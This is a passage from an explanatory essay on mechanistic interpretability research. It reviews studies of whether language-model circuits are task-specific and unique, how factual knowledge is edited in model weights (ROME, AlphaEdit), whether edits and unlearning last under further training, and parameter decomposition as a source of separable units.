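If removing addition's own circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the gap is 40 points. In the toy network with the shared component s, the gap is zero. The formula keeps the task fixed and varies the circuit. Fixing the circuit and varying the task instead would give the same average over all six tasks.

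Li and Subramani also compare each circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

They computed all three measures for circuits of whole components and for circuits of single MLP neurons.

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
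|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent but barely specific to their tasks, since removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific but less consistent, since few of the neurons that matter for one prompt matter for most of the others. Li and Subramani find the same contrast when they replace activations with averages instead of zeros.

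### Why the large circuits are not specific

The size of the circuits partly explains the result for whole components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 24, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and its addition circuit consists of 24 of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin most tasks, so a gap close to zero is unsurprising.

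The necessity scores have a related problem. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set that is supposed to match it. With RelP, the circuits contain fewer MLP blocks, but removing a circuit does little more damage to its own task than removing a matched random set, so the circuit can't be very specific to that task.

Li and Subramani also tried other circuit sizes. The gap is still mostly near zero when they keep 5% of the components for each prompt. At 1%, the addition circuit becomes specific in most models.

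Addition is also the exception in another experiment. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separated the components that the two circuits shared from those in only one, this time counting only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit contained them, or more. So a model can have components that matter mainly for one task, even if most of its circuits don't isolate them.

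The two attribution methods often select different components. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. The whole-component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average index of 0.23, which is lower than the average of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### Neurons and features that change with the prompt

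The neuron results are stronger evidence of specificity because the circuits are so small. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the hard science questions has 173 neurons, while the circuits for the other five tasks average about 2,570. Removing those 173 neurons still lowers accuracy on the hard science questions more than removing another task's circuit does on average. The separation is only partial, though. On addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions, removing the task's own circuit eliminates 55% to 100% of the model's accuracy, and removing another task's circuit eliminates 26% to 31%.

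Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on this model with the latents of sparse autoencoders. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for whole components. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. The latent circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but they weren't both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani also tried larger dictionaries on three tasks, but reuse didn't rise. They didn't test latents in any other model.

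The model may solve every prompt by the same procedure even though reuse is low. On the names task, removing the 256 latents that most prompts have in common left the accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If some latents stand for particular names, a prompt about Mary will need different ones from a prompt about Anna. The model could still follow the rule "copy the name that occurs once" in both prompts, but no fixed list of latents would express that rule. Li and Subramani ask whether researchers should define a circuit as something that varies with the input.

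### Shared machinery or failed separation?

According to Li and Subramani, two earlier groups inferred that tasks whose circuits share components also share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues (2024) reported that the circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that similar operations on strings of text have overlapping circuits, and that these circuits can be combined to represent more complex operations.

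Li and Subramani object that circuits made of whole components also overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. Overlap alone therefore can't show that two tasks share an algorithm. Mondorf and colleagues combined circuits, which gives better evidence because the result depends on what the circuits do together, not only on which components they contain.

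At least two situations could produce the same overlap. A head might copy whatever item earlier components have marked, and so serve both the names task and the colour task. Altering that head would change performance on both tasks, but the head has one function, and an engineer who knew it could predict both changes. Alternatively, one MLP block might contain some neurons that matter for names and others that matter for sums. The tasks then appear to share a part only because the researcher counted whole blocks, and altering single neurons could separate them. If the same neurons serve both tasks in different ways, as superposition allows, even that may not work.

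Much of the overlap seems to come from counting whole blocks, because the neuron circuits have a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 for any pair of tasks in any model, apart from the two sets of science questions. There is also some evidence for general machinery. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six EAP-IG circuits share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another ranks in the top 0.1% of the model's heads for attention to the main text of the prompt, and much of that attention goes to the digits in the addition task, the truth values in the logic task and the names in the names task. This pattern fits a head that gathers whatever the task is about. But Li and Subramani examined only where the heads attend, on 16 prompts per task, and left the 14 MLP blocks for future work.

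### Many circuits in very small networks

When we ask whether two tasks have separate circuits, we assume that each task has a single circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. For example, "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

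They ran every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections as if it were a complete network. In one trained network, 85 of these circuits computed XOR without error. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

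The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading.

The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues required each circuit to compute XOR correctly but not to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be larger versions of others. Two algorithms can also both match a network because it computes the intermediate steps of both. Even so, the results show that, for these networks, reproducing the behaviour isn't enough to establish that a circuit is the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control the network may accept any of several explanations, much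 as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that involve different quantities but make the same predictions. This reasoning is weaker when the question is whether mechanisms are separate, because two circuits that both compute XOR may give different predictions about what else would change if someone altered one of their parts.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can list every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. This small, single-author preprint tests models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and uses at most 11 questions per model in its main experiment.

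Yavuz follows up a demonstration in a 2026 Goodfire essay that argued that most neurons have one main job. The essay describes a riddle about *The Lion King* to which a large model answers "Scar". Removing 18 particular neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has almost no effect. Yavuz asks how many of the 18 neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing other neurons could also cause it.

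A preliminary experiment shows how zero ablation can be misleading. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons whose removal most affected a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting them to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group lowered the margin on new questions by 24%. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size with a variation of only 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a constant that later components depended on. The group was necessary for answering, but Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about any particular capital.

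The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz took the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question about who the main character is and patched them into the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching random neurons never had this effect. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model.

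Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference in 3 of 10 successful questions for the Qwen model, 7 of 10 for the Llama model and 7 of 8 for the Gemma model. Yavuz identified these pairs from the margin and didn't check what text the model would write with each one.

Whether a group of neurons contains separate sufficient sets can depend as much on the initial margin as on the neurons. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the effects add up. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons are enough to reverse it, so the group contains three separate sets that each suffice. If the margin starts at 6.5, the neurons work in the same way, but it takes seven to reverse it, and any two sets of seven must share at least two neurons. Yavuz's data fit this pattern. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 and in 4 of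 13 with a larger one, and the effects were roughly additive. But Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and all the counts concern only the 12 neurons selected at the start.

The groups of neurons were fairly specific to their questions. They had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased those questions, but their typical effect on other questions was only 9% to 18% of the margin, compared with at least 150% on their own questions. But part of the effect was general disruption, because patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin considerably.

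### Different circuits, one computation

Two circuits that differ in their parts may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that this is common when researchers extract circuits automatically. They used a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They kept the task the same and varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. For each model, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixed sample.

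Their method, ACDC, starts with all the connections between components. It replaces the value each connection carries with one from an altered prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. In every model, circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped more than circuits for words of different frequencies, which suggested specialisation, but the difference was small. In the largest model, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within a frequency band and 0.366 between bands. The low overlap within a band means that even repeated extractions for the same band gave very different circuits.

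To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started from the connections that all five conditions had in common and added those found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on its own condition).

If the added connections raise accuracy from 20% to 90% on rare words and from 20% to 87% on the others, the efficiency is 67/70, or 96%. Connections that only helped with rare words would have an efficiency near zero. Measured efficiency ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Only 1% to 2% of the connections unique to one condition reappeared in repeated extractions. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most conditions shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

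High transfer alone could also mean that the model has two different mechanisms that both work on every kind of word. The large common core makes this less likely, as does a test in which Makou and colleagues swapped activations between frequency bands without disturbing the computation. They also trained small models on a task that required either copying or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that copying and recall relied on different components, and the same methods detected the difference. The methods could still have missed very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

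A coarse test can hide such results. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the connections the method selected. Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also found that, in the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of matched size. Li and Subramani relied partly on EAP-IG and tested whether their circuits were necessary, but not whether they were sufficient. But they selected whole components and neurons, so the same weakness may not affect their circuits.

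### Circuit size across independently trained networks

Networks that perform a task equally well may also need different numbers of components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with interchange interventions. For a set of components S, μ(S) is the share of prompts on which replacing S's activations with those from another prompt makes the network give the other prompt's answer. The circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest set with μ(S) above τ.

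He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were always right. At a threshold of 0.9, ten of them had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three and one had four. They also compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from each other only in their random starting point. On the names task at the same threshold, GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two. In each of those five models, exactly one pair among the 144 heads was sufficient, so a smallest circuit can be unique under a given test.

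These sizes depend on a sharp threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the best pair of heads succeeds 90.5% of the time in one model and 89.5% in another. The first model has a circuit size of two and the second has at least three, even though the pairs may work in almost the same way. In one language model, the size at a threshold of 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training. Given Makou and colleagues' results, a difference in size is weak evidence for the "different mechanism" in the paper's title.

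The paper also gives a way to certify claims about size. Researchers keep testing until the evidence is strong enough, and the chance of ever certifying a false claim is at most 5%. He and colleagues prove that the average number of tests must be at least log(1/0.05)/D, where D measures how well one test distinguishes the true network from the most similar network in which the claim is false. Certifying that some pair succeeds more than 90% of the time takes at least about 1,260 tests on average if its true rate is 92%, and about 5,230 if it is 91%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples this minimum.

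They applied the method to seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough. Certifying such a claim takes only one set of heads that works. To certify that no smaller set would do, they had to rule out every smaller set, and checking all the pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 tests. They established that a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads to name a country's capital, while related models with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three, although all three models answer almost perfectly.

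Such a certificate shows only that a circuit is sufficient for one task. He and colleagues did not measure how changing the same heads affected other tasks, so the two heads that are sufficient for naming capitals may also be essential for answering multiple-choice questions.

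## Can one relation be changed in the weights while the others stay fixed?

The structural changes that concerned Haavelmo altered the equations of an economy, as better storage altered the apple sellers' supply equation. An ablation does less because it leaves the weights unchanged. The closest counterpart in a network is an edit to the weights, which changes an equation for every text the model processes, much as altering the engine does in Haavelmo's throttle example.

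A programmer can always replace one whole component function and leave the others alone. Changing a single relation is difficult when many relations share a component, as the fuel routes shared a chamber in Cartwright's carburettor. A single weight matrix in an MLP can help recall many facts, so correcting one fact means changing weights that the others also use.

### Two facts in one matrix

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The input, or key, represents a landmark, and the output, or value, is a pair of scores for Paris and London. The Eiffel Tower has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and the Louvre has k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys produce the value (1, 0), so the layer places both landmarks in Paris.

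To move the tower to London, we have to change its value by a = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). A rank-one edit adds to W a matrix auᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢuⱼ. The new output for any key k is

Wk + a(u·k).

The tower gets its new value if u·k₁ = 1. The Louvre keeps its old value only if u·k₂ = 0, meaning its key is orthogonal to the edit direction u. The table shows two choices of u and their effect on a third landmark with the key (0, 1).

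| Edit direction u | Eiffel Tower | Louvre | Third landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, −0.75) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.25, −0.75) |

The first edit uses the tower's own key as its direction. Since k₁·k₂ = 0.6, it also shifts the Louvre's stored location most of the way to London. The second edit leaves the Louvre unchanged but alters the third landmark. No edit that changes the tower's location can leave both other landmarks unchanged, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is orthogonal to two keys that point in different directions.

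*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends this reasoning to long series of edits. If the representations of different facts are perfectly orthogonal, an edit changes only its target. Otherwise, interference grows linearly with the number of edits.

### Editing facts in GPT models

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a rank-one edit to real language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model tended to get the answer wrong, and restored one internal state at a time. Apart from states just before the answer, the states that best recovered the answer were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where MLPs mattered more than attention.

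Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second weight matrix of one such MLP. The key k* is the average activation of the MLP's neurons at the end of the subject's name, and the direction of the edit is

u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C is a matrix that records how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text. If the tower and the Louvre were the only keys, this formula would give (1, −0.75), the direction that spares the Louvre. With more keys than dimensions, it gives the edit with the smallest total squared error over the sampled keys.

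To measure side effects, Meng and colleagues asked the model about similar subjects with the same true answer, such as the Louvre, which is in Paris like the Eiffel Tower. They counted how often the model preferred the true answer to the one they had inserted for the edited subject. ROME's edits lowered this share from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0% to 78.9% in the larger GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which one layer is trained further on the new fact, lowered it to 10.3% in GPT-J. ROME therefore came close to changing one relation alone, but these tests covered only one edit at a time and one kind of neighbouring fact.

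A successful edit at a layer doesn't show that the model had stored the fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared how much of the answer was recovered by restoring a layer's states with how well ROME worked at that layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

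Average edit success was over 96% in every tested layer but the last, so there was little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues report similar results for other editing methods and measures. This could be because a later layer can override what an earlier one writes. For example, if an early layer writes (1, 0) for the tower, editing a later layer to add (−1, 1) makes the model answer "London" without changing the relation in the early layer.

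### Protecting the other facts

An editor has to decide which other facts should stay the same before trying to protect them. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change too, but the athlete's nationality should not. Similarly, in the apple market, a new supply equation was supposed to change the price but not the demand equation. A change in another fact therefore counts against the edited relation being separate only if that fact should have stayed the same.

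*AlphaEdit* (2024) builds the orthogonality condition into its editing method. It restricts the weight change Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are the keys of the facts to preserve. This keeps the outputs for those keys exactly the same. In the toy matrix, preserving the Louvre fact requires each row of Δ to be a multiple of (1, −0.75).

Later work found that this guarantee fails in practice. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much such edits disturbed the protected outputs in LLaMA3-8B. The disturbance grew with the number of edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method without the restriction. The guarantee fails because the protected space is only approximate. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that researchers estimate this space from a finite sample of keys, so facts outside the sample may have no protection.

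Stronger protection can also weaken the intended edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection has this effect when the edited key has a large component along the protected directions. If we take the first edit in the table and remove its component along the Louvre's key, the tower moves only 64% of the way to London. Scaling the edit up can compensate, but it also magnifies the effect on every unprotected key.

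The damage can be much larger with newer models and a less targeted method. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted false facts, such as a new capital for France, into four Qwen and Gemma models. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices while the original weights stay frozen. They tested facts up to five links away from the updated ones in a graph of Wikipedia facts, where two facts are linked if they mention the same person, place or thing. They examined about 139,000 pairs, each made up of an updated fact and another fact the model had known, and the model lost the other fact in about 36% of them. Models were most likely to lose facts whose answers appear in many other facts.

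The losses also reached facts that had no person, place or thing in common with the updates. After a batch of 100 updates, Qwen3.5-9B lost about 90% of its correct answers on such facts. Gemma 4 lost 77% on one set of questions and 9% on another. Training on one relation can therefore be a very poor way to change only that relation, but LoRA fine-tuning is too broad an intervention to show that the facts can't be changed separately. Penalising the model for changing its answers on a few popular facts lowered the average loss among linked facts in Qwen3.5-9B from 80% to 68%.

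### Circuits under further training

Later training may alter a circuit even if nobody intends it to. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model reads what each of seven boxes contains and then has to name the contents of one. They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task as well as the whole model when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

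| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored about 1% or less. In all four models, the heads found the answer by passing along the position of the right item. But the two models trained on arithmetic also used more heads. Their circuits had 175, including roughly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning can also change the original heads' weights, so their component functions need not have stayed exactly the same. When Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the fine-tuned circuits into Llama-7B, its performance improved, so what these heads computed had changed in a useful way while their roles stayed much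 the same.

Over a longer period, the heads themselves may change function. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, 5.9, specialised in continuing sequences such as the days of the week. It lost this function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 was acquiring it. The model's performance on the related tasks stayed stable.

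To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each type again at every checkpoint and measured how much each step of the names task depended on them. For example, they measured the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers as a share of the effect of ablating everything earlier that could influence the name movers. Such shares were generally above 50% and did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. So some heads continued to copy the name that the S-inhibition heads leave unsuppressed, even after head 4.6 stopped doing so. The evidence covers one algorithm in one family of fairly small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that results might differ on harder tasks.

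More recent results are less stable. Li and Subramani applied their necessity test to ten checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2-1B. For most of training, removing the circuit for the names task reduced accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, by 50% to 70% of normal accuracy. After a final stage of training on selected data, the difference was only 9% to 13%. The task may have come to depend on other components, or the random sets may have become more important.

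In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. They summed the changes in every connection's causal effect and found much larger shifts in attention than in MLPs. This doesn't contradict the result for the boxes task, because the same heads can remain sufficient for most of a task while the strengths of their connections change and other heads start to contribute. The summed measure would register all of these changes, including a uniform strengthening of the original circuit.

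Their results also bear on Hase's question about where to intervene. On an arithmetic task, training only the 800 components of the initial circuit worked better than training all the weights, but no better than training 800 random components. Choosing components from the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning did help, which supports the view that the initial circuit was out of date. Chen and colleagues suggest that circuits are a better guide for factual knowledge because MLPs change less. But when they made a model forget biology, choosing components from the circuit improved forgetting by only two percentage points over choosing them at random.

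None of these studies tests autonomy in the strict sense, because training changes many relations at once and favors changes that preserve performance on the training data. An algorithm may therefore persist because training keeps repairing it, even if changing one of its parts without further training would break it.

### Do edits and deletions last?

Later training can easily erase a single edited fact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compared facts inserted by ROME with facts a model had learned in its original training. The model gave the inserted answers probabilities above 99% and the original ones about 60%, yet fine-tuning erased the inserted ones much more easily. In one case, the inserted answer "Apple" had a probability of 99.2% but dropped out of the model's top three after one and a half passes through new training data.

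When fine-tuning removes an edit, the old answer doesn't always return. In an example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit had changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". So the loss of an edit doesn't by itself show that the original relation was still in the weights.

Functions that researchers remove can also come back. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes pruning the neurons that small language models relied on to recognise names of people and places. After two rounds of retraining, one of the models, DistilBERT, had an average score within 0.022 of its original value. Other neurons, in earlier layers, had taken over the concepts. Here too the model could perform the function without the original components, though the retraining had given it a chance to learn the task again.

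Unlearning experiments try to exclude this by retraining on material that doesn't contain the removed facts, but the toy matrix shows how a fact could still return. The first edit put the tower in London and also disturbed the Louvre. Suppose we then train the layer until it places the Louvre in Paris again. Gradient descent changes W only along the Louvre's key, but that key overlaps with the tower's, so the tower's value moves from (0, 1) to (0.36, 0.64). Part of the tower's old location returns without any training on the tower. After the second edit, the Louvre is already correct, so training on it changes nothing.

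Something similar may happen in trained networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased concepts re-emerged after fine-tuning on unrelated material, and that nearly all of the weight change was along the direction of the erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that language models recovered forgotten answers when trained on sentences that had the same format as the forgotten ones but were about different people or things. Training on sentences about the same subjects in another format did not have this effect.

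Many researchers take such recoveries as a sign that unlearning hides knowledge rather than deleting it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) adds a control to this test, using models that represent the entries of a factual database as vectors. It compares the unlearned model with one trained from the start without the forgotten facts, after both receive the same further training. The second model also recovers some of the facts, though it never learned them. A fair test of deletion would therefore count only the recovery that exceeds this baseline.

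## Can other units or other training methods give autonomous components?

ROME edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the existing weights. Perhaps those weights are already a sum of such matrices, each with a separate function. If so, the separate parts would be these matrices rather than heads, neurons or dictionary latents, and an engineer could change one matrix and leave the rest alone. Some researchers look for better units like these in ordinary trained networks, while others change the training so that the network develops separate parts from the start.

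### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a method called parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each product uvᵀ is a subcomponent that reads input along the direction v and writes output along the direction u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. The matrix Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out.

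A matrix has many such splits. For example, suppose a layer copies two numbers and only ever receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one split, one subcomponent copies the first number and another copies the second, so each input needs only one of them. In another split, the subcomponents read and write along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). On the input (1, 0) they produce (½, ½) and (½, −½), which add up to the right answer, but every input needs both subcomponents. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses fewer subcomponents on each input.

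To apply this preference to a real model, the method trains a second network that gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Multiplying the subcomponent by any number from g to 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore has to stay as it is, while one with g = 0 should be dispensable and can be scaled down by any amount or removed.

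Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to minimise a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output when the multipliers take random permitted values |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging multipliers a search can find |
| Importance | Giving many subcomponents a high importance on the same token |
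| Frequency | Giving one subcomponent a high importance on many tokens |
| Remainder | A large Δ |

The frequency loss is included because one rank-one matrix can do two separate jobs. If two subcomponents write in the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. Suppose each is used on 10 tokens of a batch, never together. Merging them doesn't change the number of subcomponents used on each token, so the importance loss stays the same. The frequency loss multiplies each use of a subcomponent by log₂(1 + its total uses). It is lower when the two stay separate, at 2 × 10 × log₂ 11, or about 69, compared with 20 × log₂ 21, or about 88, when they are merged.

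### Why the ablations have to be adversarial

A useless decomposition could pass an easier test that removes all the dispensable subcomponents at once and checks that the output stays the same. Someone could create a separate subcomponent for each training text, design it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark all the others as dispensable for that text. This lookup table would fail the stricter test because its other entries also affect the output when they are left partly on.

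The stricter test also detects subcomponents that cancel each other out. If one subcomponent adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want both marked as important.

Random multipliers can miss such combinations. Suppose 1,000 dispensable subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With random multipliers between 0 and 1, the total shift is typically about 0.09. An adversary that keeps only the ones that shift the output up gets a total of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary can be too strict, because it can add up small amounts of interference that would rarely line up otherwise. They don't know how much robustness a decomposition should have, and suggest basing the standard on the ablations and edits that researchers want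 to make.

In Haavelmo's terms, the method searches for descriptions with a large ω(A). The claim "these subcomponents produce the output on this text" has to hold for every permitted setting of the other subcomponents, not only for the intact model. It also has to hold for each text separately, so if one set of subcomponents is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should handle both.

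### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use after training, and an average token needed 205.

The original model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, was 2.71. With all the subcomponents but without the remainder Δ, the error was 2.72. It was 2.84 when the multipliers were random, the same as the original model's error after 27% of its training compute. It was 2.94 when only the subcomponents with an importance above zero were kept.

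The adversarial test went much worse. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly dispensable parts therefore completely change the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be considerably more robust.

Two results make these units more promising than heads or dictionary latents. First, subcomponents of attention matrices typically had weight in every head of a layer, which could explain why single heads often make poor units. Second, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main experiment, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000. Under the same conditions, the dictionaries of comparable methods that work on activations kept splitting into more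 latents. The number of subcomponents in use therefore depends less on the researcher's choice of dictionary size than the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder does, but a stable number doesn't show that the parts can be changed separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues' study of a single sentence shows how much the choice of test matters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts this word, first by switching the rest off and then with the adversarial test.

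The simple search found six subcomponents that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 by themselves, more than the whole model does. But with the worst settings of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. So the six produce the pronoun when the others are all off, and the prediction is also right when the others are all on, but it fails for some settings in between. The adversarial search found 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 in the worst case. The six do describe something real, since they include a path that carries the information that the subject is female, but they leave out the parts that hold back competing predictions.

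A second example comes closer to testing whether two functions are separate. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favoured other closing symbols, such as ")", so the removal had mostly destroyed the information about which type of bracket was open while leaving the information that a bracket was open.

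### Do unrelated subcomponents leave each other alone?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that unrelated parts of a network should interact little. Suppose an MLP contains one circuit that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is and another that does arithmetic with the months of the year. If the two interacted, each could corrupt the other's answers, so training should discourage interaction. The subcomponents they find also seem to specialise in very different kinds of text.

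Training, however, discourages only the interference that causes errors on the training data. If the two circuits are never active on the same text, they could interfere badly without causing such errors. An intervention that activates one circuit in the other's context would then reveal the interference. The argument therefore gives better reason to expect that the parts don't disturb each other on ordinary text than that they are autonomous.

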